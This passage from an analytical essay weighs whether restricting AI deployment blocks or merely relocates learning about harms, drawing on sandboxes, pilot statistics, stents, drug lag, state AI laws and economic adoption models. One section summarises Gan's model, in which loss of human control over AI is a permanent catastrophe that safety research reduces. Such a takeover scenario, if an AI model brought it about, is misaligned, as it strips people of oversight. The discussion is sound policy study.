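Project Glasswing also differs from the economists' two-stage policy in that Anthropic chose the restriction itself. A company can end a voluntary pilot whenever it likes, for example because a competitor has released a similar model. Under the economists' policy, a regulator would decide whether the results were good enough.

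### What regulatory sandboxes have taught about safety

Britain's financial regulator introduced regulatory sandboxes in 2015, and Guerreiro and colleagues count more than 50 regulators that have adopted them since. Much of the evidence that sandboxes succeed is about funding. Cornelli and colleagues, for example, found that firms in the British scheme raised about 15% more capital after joining. This may mean investors trust companies that a regulator has examined, but it doesn't show that the products harmed fewer customers.

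Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, originally by August 2, 2026. At the end of a trial, the authority writes a report on the results and lessons, but the public can see it only if both the company and the authority agree. A sandbox could therefore reveal a serious fault without any other developer or hospital hearing about it, which would weaken the case for treating sandboxes as a substitute for wider use.

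Article 60 also allows companies to test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, including some that help decide who gets a job or a university place. A test can normally last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. In most cases, participants must give informed consent, and the company must always be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

These protections limit what a test can show. An employer can reverse an applicant's rejection while the job is still open, so a short trial can reveal many mistakes without lasting harm. But a six-month trial measures only short-run harm, and can't show whether the people an AI system chose did better over several years.

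Companies also have more time before they need a sandbox to prepare for the Act's main rules. Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, opened a sandbox called the AI Airlock in 2024. Its pilot covered a handful of medical products, including software that drafts the summary of a radiology report. The regulator and the companies worked on questions such as how to test for invented statements, explain an output to a doctor and monitor a product once hospitals use it. The pilot mainly produced knowledge about testing and regulation. That knowledge may help companies find failures later, but it gives little evidence of how often these products would harm patients in ordinary use.

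Utah's programme is closer to real use. A 2024 law set up a state office for AI policy, which can temporarily relax some rules for companies that want to test a product. The office first studied AI in mental health, and a 2025 law on mental health chatbots followed. That law requires companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and restricts what companies may do with users' data. Lawmakers thus learned enough to write more specific rules, but the rules don't measure how often chatbots harm people.

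In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for common long-term conditions. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could renew that class by itself. If they found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be 1.2% under the 3/n rule, or about one renewal in 83. The checks can therefore rule out frequent mistakes, but not the occasional renewal of a drug that has become dangerous for the patient. The programme can show more only if Utah keeps following patients after the checks end.

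### When a pilot gives the wrong answer

Even a large pilot can mislead if its participants differ from later users. Suppose an AI system fails for 1 in 50 patients over 80 and for nobody else. In a hospital where a fifth of patients are over 80, it will fail for 0.4% of all patients. But if only 10 of the 1,000 volunteers in a pilot are over 80, there is an 82% chance that the pilot will find no failures. If it finds none, the hospital would calculate an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, which is below the true rate even though the arithmetic is correct.

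Recruiting more volunteers of the same kind would not solve this. The hospital would have to recruit older patients deliberately and report their results separately. Consent makes this harder because people who distrust AI, are very ill or don't speak the main language may be less likely to take part. Places can be unrepresentative too. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised this concern about Waymo's data, because its cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

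Supervision can hide failures, because when a safety driver brakes to prevent a collision, nobody sees whether the car would have stopped by itself. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers study such incidents afterwards to estimate what the car would have done. The estimate can be good if the car was about to hit a wall, but it is harder to make if another driver might have moved out of the way. A company that counts only crashes would make its car look safer than it is, while one that counts every intervention as a crash would make it look more dangerous than it is.

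Supervisors can also stop paying attention, in which case they make a pilot less informative without making it safe enough. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber had not designed its software to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, a weakness its engineers could have tested for on a closed track.

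A hospital faces the same choice when it decides how soon to remove radiologists from a pilot of AI that reads X-rays. It could start with cases where a delay would do little harm, and have radiologists check the X-rays a day later. Patients would face some risk, but only for a short time, and the hospital would learn whether they understood their results and whether they came back when their symptoms got worse.

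Some problems appear only when many people use a system. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars could treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. During the power cut, so many cars asked at once that the staff fell behind. In a pilot with ten cars, the staff could probably have answered every request immediately.

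Ten cars would have caused almost none of the delays that the whole fleet caused. The economists' model doesn't capture this well, because it assumes that harm to other people grows in proportion to the number of users. Under that assumption, a regulator could take the harm from a pilot covering 1% of users and multiply it by 100. A small pilot may also understate the harm from AI systems that write news or give financial advice, if their effects depend on many people receiving similar answers.

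A company can look for such problems without a full release by widening a pilot in steps and testing at each step for the demands of the next. For example, Waymo could simulate a power cut in which every car in a larger fleet requests help at once, then hire more staff or change the software before adding the cars. Such tests only cover problems that someone has thought of, but gradual expansion at least gives the company a chance to notice delays getting longer from other causes while it can still take cars off the road.

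## Whether a restriction stops the learning or moves it

A California hospital can learn about an AI system from its own silent trials and from other hospitals that use the same product. The argument's fourth premise is that a restriction reduces total learning instead of moving it to another place or method. The fifth is that the lost learning harms people when AI later takes over the role.

### Comparing two versions of 2036

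Suppose California drops its rule against unsupervised clinical AI in 2036, and its hospitals let a system clear X-rays alone for the first time. The learning lost to the rule is the difference between how reliable that system is in 2036 and how reliable it would have been by then if the rule had never existed. The system's improvement since 2026 doesn't measure this loss, because much of that improvement would have happened with or without the rule.

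In an invented example, the system misses 10 diseases per 1,000 patients today. In 2036 it would miss 2 per 1,000 without the rule and 2.5 with it. The rule would then cause 0.5 more missed diseases per 1,000 patients, even though the system would miss 7.5 fewer than it does today. If the gap lasted for the first 100,000 patients and then closed, 50 of them would go home with a disease that the system would have caught without the rule.

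Bishop and Bloomfield's upper limit on the failure rate, N/(e·t), where t is the number of cases so far, gives a rough idea of how large the gap might be. About one American in nine lives in California, so if hospitals in the other states used the system at the same rate per head, California's rule would remove about a ninth of the American cases and raise the limit by about an eighth. If every state passed the same rule, t would be zero and the formula would give no limit.

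### Knowledge from other places, other tasks and newer models

That calculation assumes that a fault found in Ohio also exists in California, and that the vendor hears about it and fixes it for everyone. This is plausible when one company runs the same software everywhere, but less so between rivals, who may see only a short recall notice.

Developers can also learn from the other jobs that a general-purpose model does. For example, the training that helped OpenAI's long-running model remember its instructions should also help if a hospital later uses the model to follow a patient's records for hours, even if no hospital has tried that. A narrow system benefits less from work in other fields, because developers can't learn from a coding assistant whether an X-ray reader mistakes a rib for a tumour.

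By 2036, the vendor will probably have replaced its 2026 system several times. If Trager is right that lessons carry over poorly from one model to the next, a state that did not use the early models will have missed less. It will mostly have missed things that outlast a model, such as tests, monitoring tools and the habit of reporting failures.

### What a late adopter still has to learn for itself

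Some faults appear only with local cases. The kidney model failed its first silent trial mainly because the new scans came in a different file format, and using it in another hospital would not have revealed that. Each organisation also has to learn how to fit a system into its own work. A hospital has to decide who phones a patient when the system's result is uncertain, and check whether anyone does. It can copy another hospital's procedure, but its own staff still need practice with it.

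Regulators learn from experience too. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) for proposed changes to its driverless vehicle rules, the California Department of Motor Vehicles attributes new requirements for remote staff partly to its own experience. The department redefined "driver's seat" to include a standing position because it had come across vehicles whose drivers stood. It also proposed asking for the software version on permit forms to track risks by version. Officials who had never supervised a driverless vehicle might not have thought of these changes.

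### What doctors learned about heart stents

Medical devices are a useful parallel because Europe and the United States have let doctors use the same products at different times and on different evidence. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) studied coronary stents, small metal mesh tubes that doctors place in narrowed heart arteries. Their data cover 2004 to 2013 and include monthly purchases by 416 European and 372 American hospitals.

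The US Food and Drug Administration required makers to show that a stent was safe and effective, which usually meant a large randomised trial. The European Union left approval to private certifying bodies, which accepted smaller trials. European doctors therefore had an average of 39 stents to choose from, compared with 11 for American doctors. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe an average of 10 months earlier. But makers had published a trial before market entry for only 20% of stents in Europe, compared with 86% in the United States.

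Grennan and Town used this difference to compare stents within Europe. Some stents sold there were also in American trials at the time, and others were not. If European doctors learned about stents by using them, their demand for both kinds should have stabilized as they found out which ones worked well.

Market shares settled only for the stents in American trials. The economists measured how much stents' market shares varied, after allowing for each stent's average popularity. This variation started at similar levels in both groups. Over two years, it fell by more than half for the stents in American trials, and doctors used them more. It fell by about 15% for the other stents, which could have been chance.

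This comparison is noisy on its own, because the difference between the two declines is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The economists' full model, which also uses prices and individual hospitals' choices, gives a clearer result. On the model's scale, a month of American trials added 1.61 units of information (standard error 0.67), while a month of ordinary use added 0.00 (standard error 0.23).

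The CoStar stent is an example of American trial results affecting the European market. Early evidence from a small sample was promising, but CoStar performed worse than existing stents in the full American trial. Its European market share then collapsed.

Grennan and Town also checked whether something else about the two markets could explain the pattern. They looked at angioplasty balloons, which Europe and the United States regulated similarly, and found no sign of the same learning. They attribute the lack of learning from use to the fact that nobody in Europe was systematically collecting data that linked the stent a patient received to what happened to her afterwards.

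This counts against the argument that use makes products safer. Europe adopted early and used far more products, but it learned mainly from trials that the United States required. By the same estimate, American doctors could learn almost nothing from Europe's earlier use.

The study is a limited guide to AI. It measures how doctors learn which stent to choose, while the argument about AI is largely about developers fixing products they have already sold, and a maker can't update a stent inside a patient's artery. Both regions already tested for basic safety, so the study compares evidence of effectiveness and can't show what would happen without any safety testing.

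Evidence on device safety is mixed. A study by Hwang and colleagues, reported by TCTMD, found that medical devices approved more quickly in the EU face more safety alerts. According to Grennan and Town, however, Boston Consulting Group found no difference in recalls for devices sold in both the EU and the US.

### The price of waiting and the free-rider problem

Grennan and Town also estimated how much testing before sale would be best. Longer trials reduce the risk of choosing a poor stent, but they delay good ones and cost about $1.6 million a month, which keeps some products off the market. The total of patients' benefits and makers' profits, after costs, was highest with trials 16 or 17 months longer than Europe required. It was then 3.9% to 6.3% higher than under Europe's rules. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

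Europe had a reason not to follow it, since Europeans were already getting results from American trials without having to run them. When the economists counted those results, the best extra trial length for Europe fell to between 6 and 13 months, and the gain fell to between 1.0% and 2.7%. If the United States had stopped requiring the extra trials, Europe would have lost 6.4% of its total benefit from stents.

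States face a harsher form of the same temptation with AI. A state that waits can learn from failures elsewhere, while the early errors harm patients in other states. Each state loses little by restricting AI as long as enough others go first, but if they all wait, nobody produces the knowledge they are waiting for. Companies won't necessarily produce it either, because in the stent model longer trials often cost manufacturers more than they gained from them.

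The economists also modeled a case where doctors learned as much from ordinary use as from a trial, at no extra cost. Europe would then have no reason to require longer trials before sale, and the total benefit would be up to 18% higher than with no learning from use. This is good support for early adoption, but only where someone records what happens to patients, which nobody did in the market their data come from.

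### Drugs that reached Americans late

Research on drugs comes closer to the comparison that the fourth premise needs, because it measures how safe drugs are after they reach a country late. *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* (Olson, 2013) examined drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004, and found that those used abroad for longer before American approval caused fewer adverse reactions after it. Grabowski and Wang found a similar pattern for 1993 to 2003, when drugs that reached the United States sooner after their foreign launch had more serious adverse events.

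On this evidence, waiting made the late adopter safer. The learning had moved abroad, and American patients benefited from it. The stent case may have differed because doctors can notice and report a serious reaction to a drug one patient at a time, but they need many comparable patients to see that one stent works slightly better than another.

Olson also found that drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than those launched first abroad. She suggests that companies may have chosen the United States first when they had a stronger product. If so, part of the apparent benefit of waiting could come from differences between the drugs.

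To run the same test on AI, researchers would need a system that some places allowed early and others late, with failure rates from both groups after the late places allowed it. California's rule on driverless trucks could eventually provide such a case.

### California's bar on driverless trucks

California let driverless cars onto its roads in stages. During that time, it barred autonomous vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more, even from testing (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The state removed the bar on April 28, 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026), and manufacturers may now apply for permits.

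The change took years. Mishra (2026) reports that Governor Newsom vetoed a bill in 2023 that would have kept heavy driverless trucks out, and that the department then began working on rules to let them in. The department published a draft in 2024 and revised rules in 2025. The last comment period that FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* covers closed in December 2025.

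Testing went ahead elsewhere in the meantime. *California Wants Input on Autonomous Truck Regs* (Lockridge, 2024) describes Texas as a centre of driverless trucking because California did not allow even tests, and gives Aurora's Houston facility as an example. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that California, home to several of the companies, had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona. These trade reports support the view that the ban moved learning to other states. They don't establish how much the ban reduced total learning, since neither estimates how many miles companies would have driven in California. Texas also has a great deal of freight and might have attracted the trucks anyway.

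California's new rules for autonomous trucks let companies do most of their required testing in other states, which suggests that the state expects much of what they learn there to apply in California. A company's trucks must cover 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then 500,000 without one. At least 200,000 of those 1,000,000 miles must be in California, according to Inside Global Tech, and the rest can be in places such as Texas.

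According to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*, the department's 2025 proposal would accept those outside miles only if the manufacturer summarised its collisions, hard braking and disengagements (moments when the automated system stops driving). California could then learn from Texas's experience only to the extent that companies recorded it.

A million miles is not much evidence, since even Kalra and Paddock's least demanding test requires 1.6 million miles without a crash. The local requirement makes more sense as a check for problems that driving in Texas would not reveal, such as dense winter fog in California's Central Valley.

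The department could also draw on years of supervising driverless cars. San Francisco's firefighters had complained that robotaxis obstructed them. The new rules require companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and to move their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. A state that had banned driverless cars as well as trucks would have had to learn about this problem from scratch or copy another state's rules.

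So California's truck ban probably reduced local experience but did little to slow general learning. Nobody has yet measured whether the lost experience causes more crashes, because the state has only just allowed the trucks. The new rules require companies to report their mileage, so researchers should be able to compare the first Californian trucks with trucks elsewhere, if other states collect similar figures and the researchers account for differences in roads.

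### What Illinois prevents people from learning about AI therapy

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* restricts AI in clinical work more than California's law does. It lets licensed therapists use AI for support tasks but not in conversation with clients.

| Use of AI | Illinois law | What a clinic can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing and routine messages | Allowed | How well AI does office work |
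| Preparing therapy notes | Allowed, with written notice and consent if anyone records or transcribes the session | How accurate the notes are |
| Analysing anonymised data on clients' progress | Allowed if a therapist reviews it | Whether AI finds real trends |
| Drafting treatment plans | Apparently allowed if a therapist reviews and approves them | How often therapists reject or change a draft |
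| Detecting emotions or mental states | Forbidden | Nothing |
| Talking with clients as part of therapy | Forbidden | Nothing |
| Making therapeutic decisions independently | Forbidden | Nothing |

The law also seems to rule out some harmless ways of learning. In a silent trial, an AI system would draft treatment plans that the therapist never saw, so the plans couldn't affect patients. But the law bars therapists from letting AI generate such plans "without review and approval", so on a literal reading the trial would be illegal. A hidden system that listened to sessions for signs of suicidal intent would probably be illegal too, because it would be detecting a mental state. The law has no exception for research, and each violation can cost up to $10,000.

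Therapists could get round part of this by writing their own plan before reviewing the AI system's, which would show where the two differ. But it would not show how a client responds to a machine, because the ban on therapeutic communication applies even when a therapist supervises the session.

People in Illinois can still talk to AI about their problems. The law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and it probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that makes no such claim, though the text doesn't settle this. Developers can learn something from those conversations, but the records are poor because they lack a clinician's assessment of the user before and after. Illinois has therefore blocked the kind of use most likely to produce good records.

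Other states can supply much of the missing evidence. Utah permits mental health chatbots under disclosure rules. If someone there follows up with the patients, the results should apply fairly well to Illinois, because depressed patients in Salt Lake City and Chicago probably differ less than a Texas road and a California mountain pass do. Illinois would still have to learn how its own clinics should take over when an AI therapist can't handle a case.

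### When the role never opens

All of these drawbacks depend on the fifth premise, that AI will eventually get the role. The Illinois law has no end date and sets no standard that an AI system could meet to be allowed. Its stated purpose is partly to protect people from "unqualified" providers, a concern that better technology might one day address. But the law is also meant to ensure that licensed or certified professionals deliver therapy, and a more reliable AI system would still not meet that aim.

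If Illinois keeps the law permanently, it will never allow AI therapy, so learning late will do no harm there. Patients might still lose something, such as cheap treatment at three in the morning, but that loss would come from not having AI therapy, and earlier practice would not have reduced it.

A later legislature may repeal a mandate that was meant to be permanent, so the mandate's expected harm depends on the chance of repeal. In the X-ray example, California's rule led to 50 extra missed diseases after it ended. If there were only a 30% chance that the state would ever lift the rule, the expected number would be 15. If other places deploy the AI first, the state may also wait to lift its mandate until they have found and fixed the worst faults.

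## When faster adoption is the better way to learn: the formal models

The sixth premise is that the harm done while learning is smaller than the harm that the learning prevents. Economists have built several models of this trade-off since 2023, and their recommendations range from adopting AI everywhere at once to waiting. They disagree mostly because they assume different things about where knowledge of harm comes from and whether people can undo adoption.

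Most of these models suit cases where the harm is bounded. For example, an AI system that misreads X-rays could injure patients every year, but the state would still exist and could withdraw it.

### Gans's model of two periods

The main formal case for faster adoption is Gans (2025), *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. In his model, a government chooses how widely to adopt an AI system in a first period and chooses again in a second. The 2024 conference draft sets out the full model, which has five quantities.

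- x is the share of full adoption in the first period, from 0 to 1.
- b is the benefit of full adoption in one period.
- d is the damage that full adoption does in one period if the system is harmful. It is larger than b, so nobody would knowingly adopt a harmful system.
- μ is the probability, before any use, that the system is harmful. (In the pilot model above, μ was the number of users.)
- δ is the weight on the second period, a little below 1 because people value later benefits less.

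If the system is harmful, the chance that the government notices during the first period is also x, so it is 50% at half adoption and 100% at full adoption. If the government notices no harm, its estimate of the probability that the system is harmful falls from μ to μ(1 − x)/(1 − μx). For example, an estimate of 30% falls to about 18% after half adoption.

Suppose b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. If the government could never learn anything, full adoption would be worth b − μd per period, so the government should adopt only if μ is below b/d = 0.25.

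Now suppose that use teaches and the government can withdraw the system. Full adoption in the first period is then worth

(b − μd) + δ(1 − μ)b

The first part is the expected result of the first period. In the second, the government keeps a harmless system and gains b, or drops a harmful one and gains nothing. The total is positive as long as μ is below

(1 + δ)b/(d + δb) = 1.9/4.9 ≈ 0.39

The government accepts an expected loss now in exchange for information when μ is between 0.25 and 0.39. At μ = 0.3, it expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second.

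A cautious start is worse than either extreme here. At μ = 0.3, the government would learn so little from a first step below 22% that it still wouldn't want to adopt in the second period, even if no harm had turned up, so the early loss would bring no benefit.

Gans's calculation includes the benefits of AI, while the sixth premise compares only harm with harm. The example fails that narrower test, because full adoption at μ = 0.3 causes expected damage of 1.2 in the first period, compared with 1.08 if the government had waited and then adopted without having learned anything. Early adoption is worthwhile in the example only because it also brings benefits.

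The premise is more plausible if the second period is much longer than the first. Suppose a year of use causes damage of 1.2 and reveals the harm. If the system would otherwise stay in use for ten more years, stopping it then prevents later damage of about 12. Giving the second period ten times the weight of the first also raises the cutoff for adoption from 0.39 to 0.79.

The case for speed therefore depends on noticing harm quickly. Gans assumes that full adoption always reveals harm within one period, but hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis model before a large outside study showed how many cases it missed. If full adoption had a 50% chance of revealing the harm, the original cutoff would fall from 0.39 to about 0.30, not far above the cutoff of 0.25 without any learning.

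### When adoption cannot be undone

In Gans's irreversible case, the government can expand adoption in the second period but can't reduce it. If it finds harm after adopting a share x, it has to live with that share. Assuming it adopts fully when it finds nothing, the expected value is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) × x(1 − x)

The first part is the value of the same adoption without learning. The second part, the value of learning, contains x, the chance of noticing the harm, and 1 − x, the share that the government can still keep free of the system. With full adoption, the government is sure to find the harm but can no longer avoid any of it, so learning has no value.

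The best first step is the point where the slope of this expression is zero:

x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b))

At μ = 0.2, the formula gives about 0.69, so a government that thinks AI is probably harmless should hold back almost a third of adoption until it knows more. Full adoption is best when μ is below b/((1 + δ)d − δb), or about 0.15, the point at which the formula reaches 1. Above about 0.29, even the best first step has an expected loss, so the government should not adopt at all.

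| Probability that the system is harmful | Best first step if adoption is reversible | Best first step if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Full adoption | Full adoption |
| 0.15 to 0.29 | Full adoption | Partial adoption, falling from 100% to about 41% |
| 0.29 to 0.39 | Full adoption | None |
| Above 0.39 | None | None |

Being able to learn can lead a pessimistic government to adopt more, even when adoption is irreversible. Between 0.25 and 0.29, a government that couldn't learn would refuse the system, but one that can learn should adopt it partly. An optimistic government, below 0.25, becomes more cautious when it can learn, because waiting for news then has some value.

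Three formulas in Gans's draft don't follow from these payoffs. His formula for the reversible cutoff gives 0.61 in the example, although full adoption already has an expected loss of 0.55 at μ = 0.5. His formula for the partial step gives 0.94 instead of 0.69, and the one for the upper cutoff for irreversible adoption gives 0.33 instead of 0.29. Correcting these formulas doesn't change his conclusions about when learning favours faster adoption.

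Reversibility greatly increases the expected value in this example. At μ = 0.2, the best policy has an expected value of 0.92 if adoption is reversible and 0.43 if it isn't. When adoption is irreversible, choosing the ideal first step instead of full adoption raises the value only from 0.38 to 0.43. A hospital in this position would gain far more by keeping enough radiologists to take the work back than by choosing the right pace.

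Gans doesn't model why adoption might be irreversible. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, studies one possible reason. In his theoretical model, people do a task themselves or with AI, and tend to copy more successful peers. Their skills improve with practice and erode when they rely on AI. A temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can leave people dependent on it after the advantage has gone. Two groups that start with the same average skill and AI use can end up in opposite states, depending on whether the experts are among those who use AI.

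If Lambiotte is right, a hospital could start in Gans's reversible case and gradually move into the irreversible one, because its radiologists might still be employed but out of practice. This is a model, and it doesn't show how fast real radiologists lose their skills.

A government can also reduce the damage a harmful system would do, for instance by paying for follow-up visits. This makes adoption safer but learning less valuable, because there is less harm to discover. When adoption is reversible, learning adds δμ(d − b) to the value of full adoption in the first period. At μ = 0.2, halving the damage from 4 to 2 lowers this gain from 0.54 to 0.18. Gans therefore treats protection against harm and learning from use as substitutes.

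### If knowledge comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) recommend more caution. They model a technology that could raise productivity in many sectors but might also cause great damage through misuse. They assume that society learns about the danger over time, no matter how little it uses the technology. The best policy is usually to adopt slowly at first and speed up as the estimated risk falls.

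In their model, faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt at the wrong pace when they don't bear all the damage they cause. Gans's model has a single planner who weighs everyone's benefits and harms, so his case for speed doesn't imply that companies should release products as fast as they like. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough, which gives some support to rules for particular roles, such as California's on clinical work.

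Gans shows that his advice differs from theirs mainly because they assume a different source of knowledge. He calls their source "lab learning". To add this to his two-period model, he assumes that if harm exists, researchers find it in the first period with a fixed probability, λ, that doesn't depend on adoption.

In the irreversible example with μ = 0.2, the best first step depends on where knowledge comes from, even when the benefits, the damage and the probability of harm are the same. It is 69% adoption if knowledge comes only from use, and no adoption if knowledge comes only from the lab and λ is 0.5. In the lab case, the government expects 0.45 from waiting for the results, compared with 0.38 from adopting fully at once.

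Waiting for a lab's results can be better than full adoption even when adoption is reversible. At μ = 0.3, full adoption is worth 0.43 in total. Waiting is worth more if the lab would detect harm, when it exists, at least 75% of the time, because the government avoids the first-period loss of 0.2.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how much laboratory studies can detect. Gans thinks they can find direct effects but will miss those that appear only after many people have changed their behaviour. In his example, a short study of AI in schools might find that it makes assessment harder and discourages pupils, even though they might gain from personalised teaching in the longer term. A regulator who relied on that study might then delay a harmless product. Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, concludes that a pause is worthwhile only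 if people learn about the harms during it.

Earlier cases give mixed support for Gans's assumption. The GPT-4o update fits it, but a silent trial was enough to expose the kidney model's failure. Grennan and Town estimate that European doctors learned almost nothing about heart stents from ordinary use, so wider adoption would have produced almost no news, in Gans's terms.

Restrictions may also lead developers to give up on a product, in which case nobody will study it in the lab either. None of these calculations include that possibility. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

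### If a small pilot reveals nearly as much

Gans's case for full adoption depends heavily on the assumption that the chance of noticing harm is proportional to use. Guerreiro and colleagues instead assume in their pilot formula that the first users are the most informative.

Suppose a pilot at 5% of full scale has a 90% chance of revealing harm if it exists, and the government adopts fully in the second period if the pilot reveals none. With the same benefits and damage as before, the expected values are as follows.

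| Probability of harm, and whether adoption is reversible | Full adoption at once | 5% pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, reversible | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 20%, irreversible | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 30%, reversible | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 30%, irreversible | −0.38 | 0.50 |

The pilot is better in three of the four cases. In the fourth, full adoption is better, mainly because the system is already a good bet and the government would lose most of a period's benefits by waiting. The extra information from full use is only a small part of the reason.

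If adoption is reversible and the probability of harm is 30%, the pilot beats full adoption as long as it would reveal the harm at least about 77% of the time, so it doesn't need to reach 90%. Whether a real pilot can do that depends on how common the failures are. For rare failures, doubling the number of patients roughly doubles the chance of noticing one, which is close to what Gans assumes.

However, his model also requires d to be larger than b, meaning that the damage from a harmful system outweighs all its benefits. A fault that affects one patient in 100,000 can do that only if it is extremely severe. So the assumption that favours full adoption fits best where the harm is rare and severe, which is the kind of harm a hospital would least like to discover by letting it happen. A pilot is usually enough to detect common, milder faults.

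### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator seldom knows in advance whether people will learn more by using a technology or by waiting. In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a firm learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. In each period, it decides how far to scale up, and it can't scale back down. The two kinds of learning can interact, for example when a side effect appears only after enough people have used a product for long enough.

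The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, perhaps because it keeps more of the gains if the technology turns out well or bears less of the harm if it turns out badly. The regulator doesn't know exactly how the firm learns or how strongly it favours risk, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result.

They find that it is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. She sets the cap to match how fast she would scale up the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. The firm may scale up more slowly than the cap allows.

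The cap works because the firm likes risk. If the firm goes as fast as the cap allows, society gets the path that the regulator would have chosen. If it goes more slowly, it probably knows something discouraging or expects to learn something soon. If even a risk-loving firm prefers to slow down, slowing down should also suit society, so the regulator has no reason to penalise it.

Other policies can match this guarantee at the outset. But Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This matters because a company that expects the rules to change may alter its behaviour to influence them.

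California's new rules for driverless trucks work roughly like this, since a company must complete a set mileage with safety drivers before it may test without them. The Illinois therapy law is more like a ban with no provision for loosening it in response to new evidence.

A regulator can't calculate how high to set the limit from the result alone. She also needs her own estimates of the danger and of what she would learn from each increase in scale. A policy that guarantees an outcome in the worst case may also do poorly on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves think the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them.

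### When safety knowledge comes from research

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a third source of knowledge. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. The harm is a permanent loss of human control over AI, so nobody could learn from it and try again. The paper is useful here mainly because in it safety knowledge makes every later AI model less dangerous, instead of only revealing whether there is a danger.

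The monthly hazard, which is roughly the chance of catastrophe in a month when that chance is small, is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of operating the current model, k is the danger of each advance to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

Gan asks whether a regulator can keep the hazard below a ceiling without delaying progress by more than a year, since a longer delay might let a rival catch up. He takes most of his main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its example, unrestricted development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. These figures are judgements, and Gan says his results show only what follows from them.

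Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the company has to halve it almost six times. At the assumed productivity of safety research, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to that research. The halvings therefore take at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

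Spending the first year entirely on safety research and then following the original development path a year late comes close to this minimum. Computing power grows so fast in the scenario that the delayed development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, so the rest can go to more safety research. This policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

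In Gan's model, deployment contributes modestly to learning about safety. Gan assumes that half of the normal growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power, and gives studying deployed models as an example. If the company stopped all research and only served customers, it would therefore learn about safety half as fast as usual. If it moved the computing power from its other research into safety, it would learn 2.16 times as fast as usual.

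Gan's formula keeps that free half even when the company stops serving customers, as in the policy above. In the formula, a company would therefore lose no knowledge by withdrawing its products, contrary to what supporters of learning from use believe. If the free half disappeared along with the customers, the fastest possible learning would be about 18% slower. Safety research would then have to be at least 70% as productive as assumed, instead of 57%, for any policy to keep both promises.

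The best time to learn also depends on how well knowledge carries over from one AI model to the next. If it carries over fully and research is equally productive throughout, a year's pause for safety research works best at the start and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, and half the early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best pause starts after about nine months and leaves a risk of 27%. Trager's doubt about whether lessons carry over is therefore a reason to do some learning later, on models closer to the dangerous ones.

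### Finding harm and repairing it

Most of these calculations treat learning as finding out whether a system is harmful. In Gans's model, a government that discovers harm can only withdraw the system or leave it in use. The wider argument for deployment relies more on being able to fix systems, as when Waymo updated its cars after they had passed stopped school buses.

Adding repair to Gans's example strengthens the case for faster adoption. Suppose developers can always fix the harm by the second period, at no cost. Full adoption is then worth b − μd in the first period and δb in the second, and the cutoff rises from 0.39 to (1 + δ)b/d, or about 0.48. The cutoff is the same whether or not adoption is reversible, because nobody needs to withdraw a system that works. Reliable repair can make up for irreversibility, so the second premise matters most where adoption is hard to reverse.

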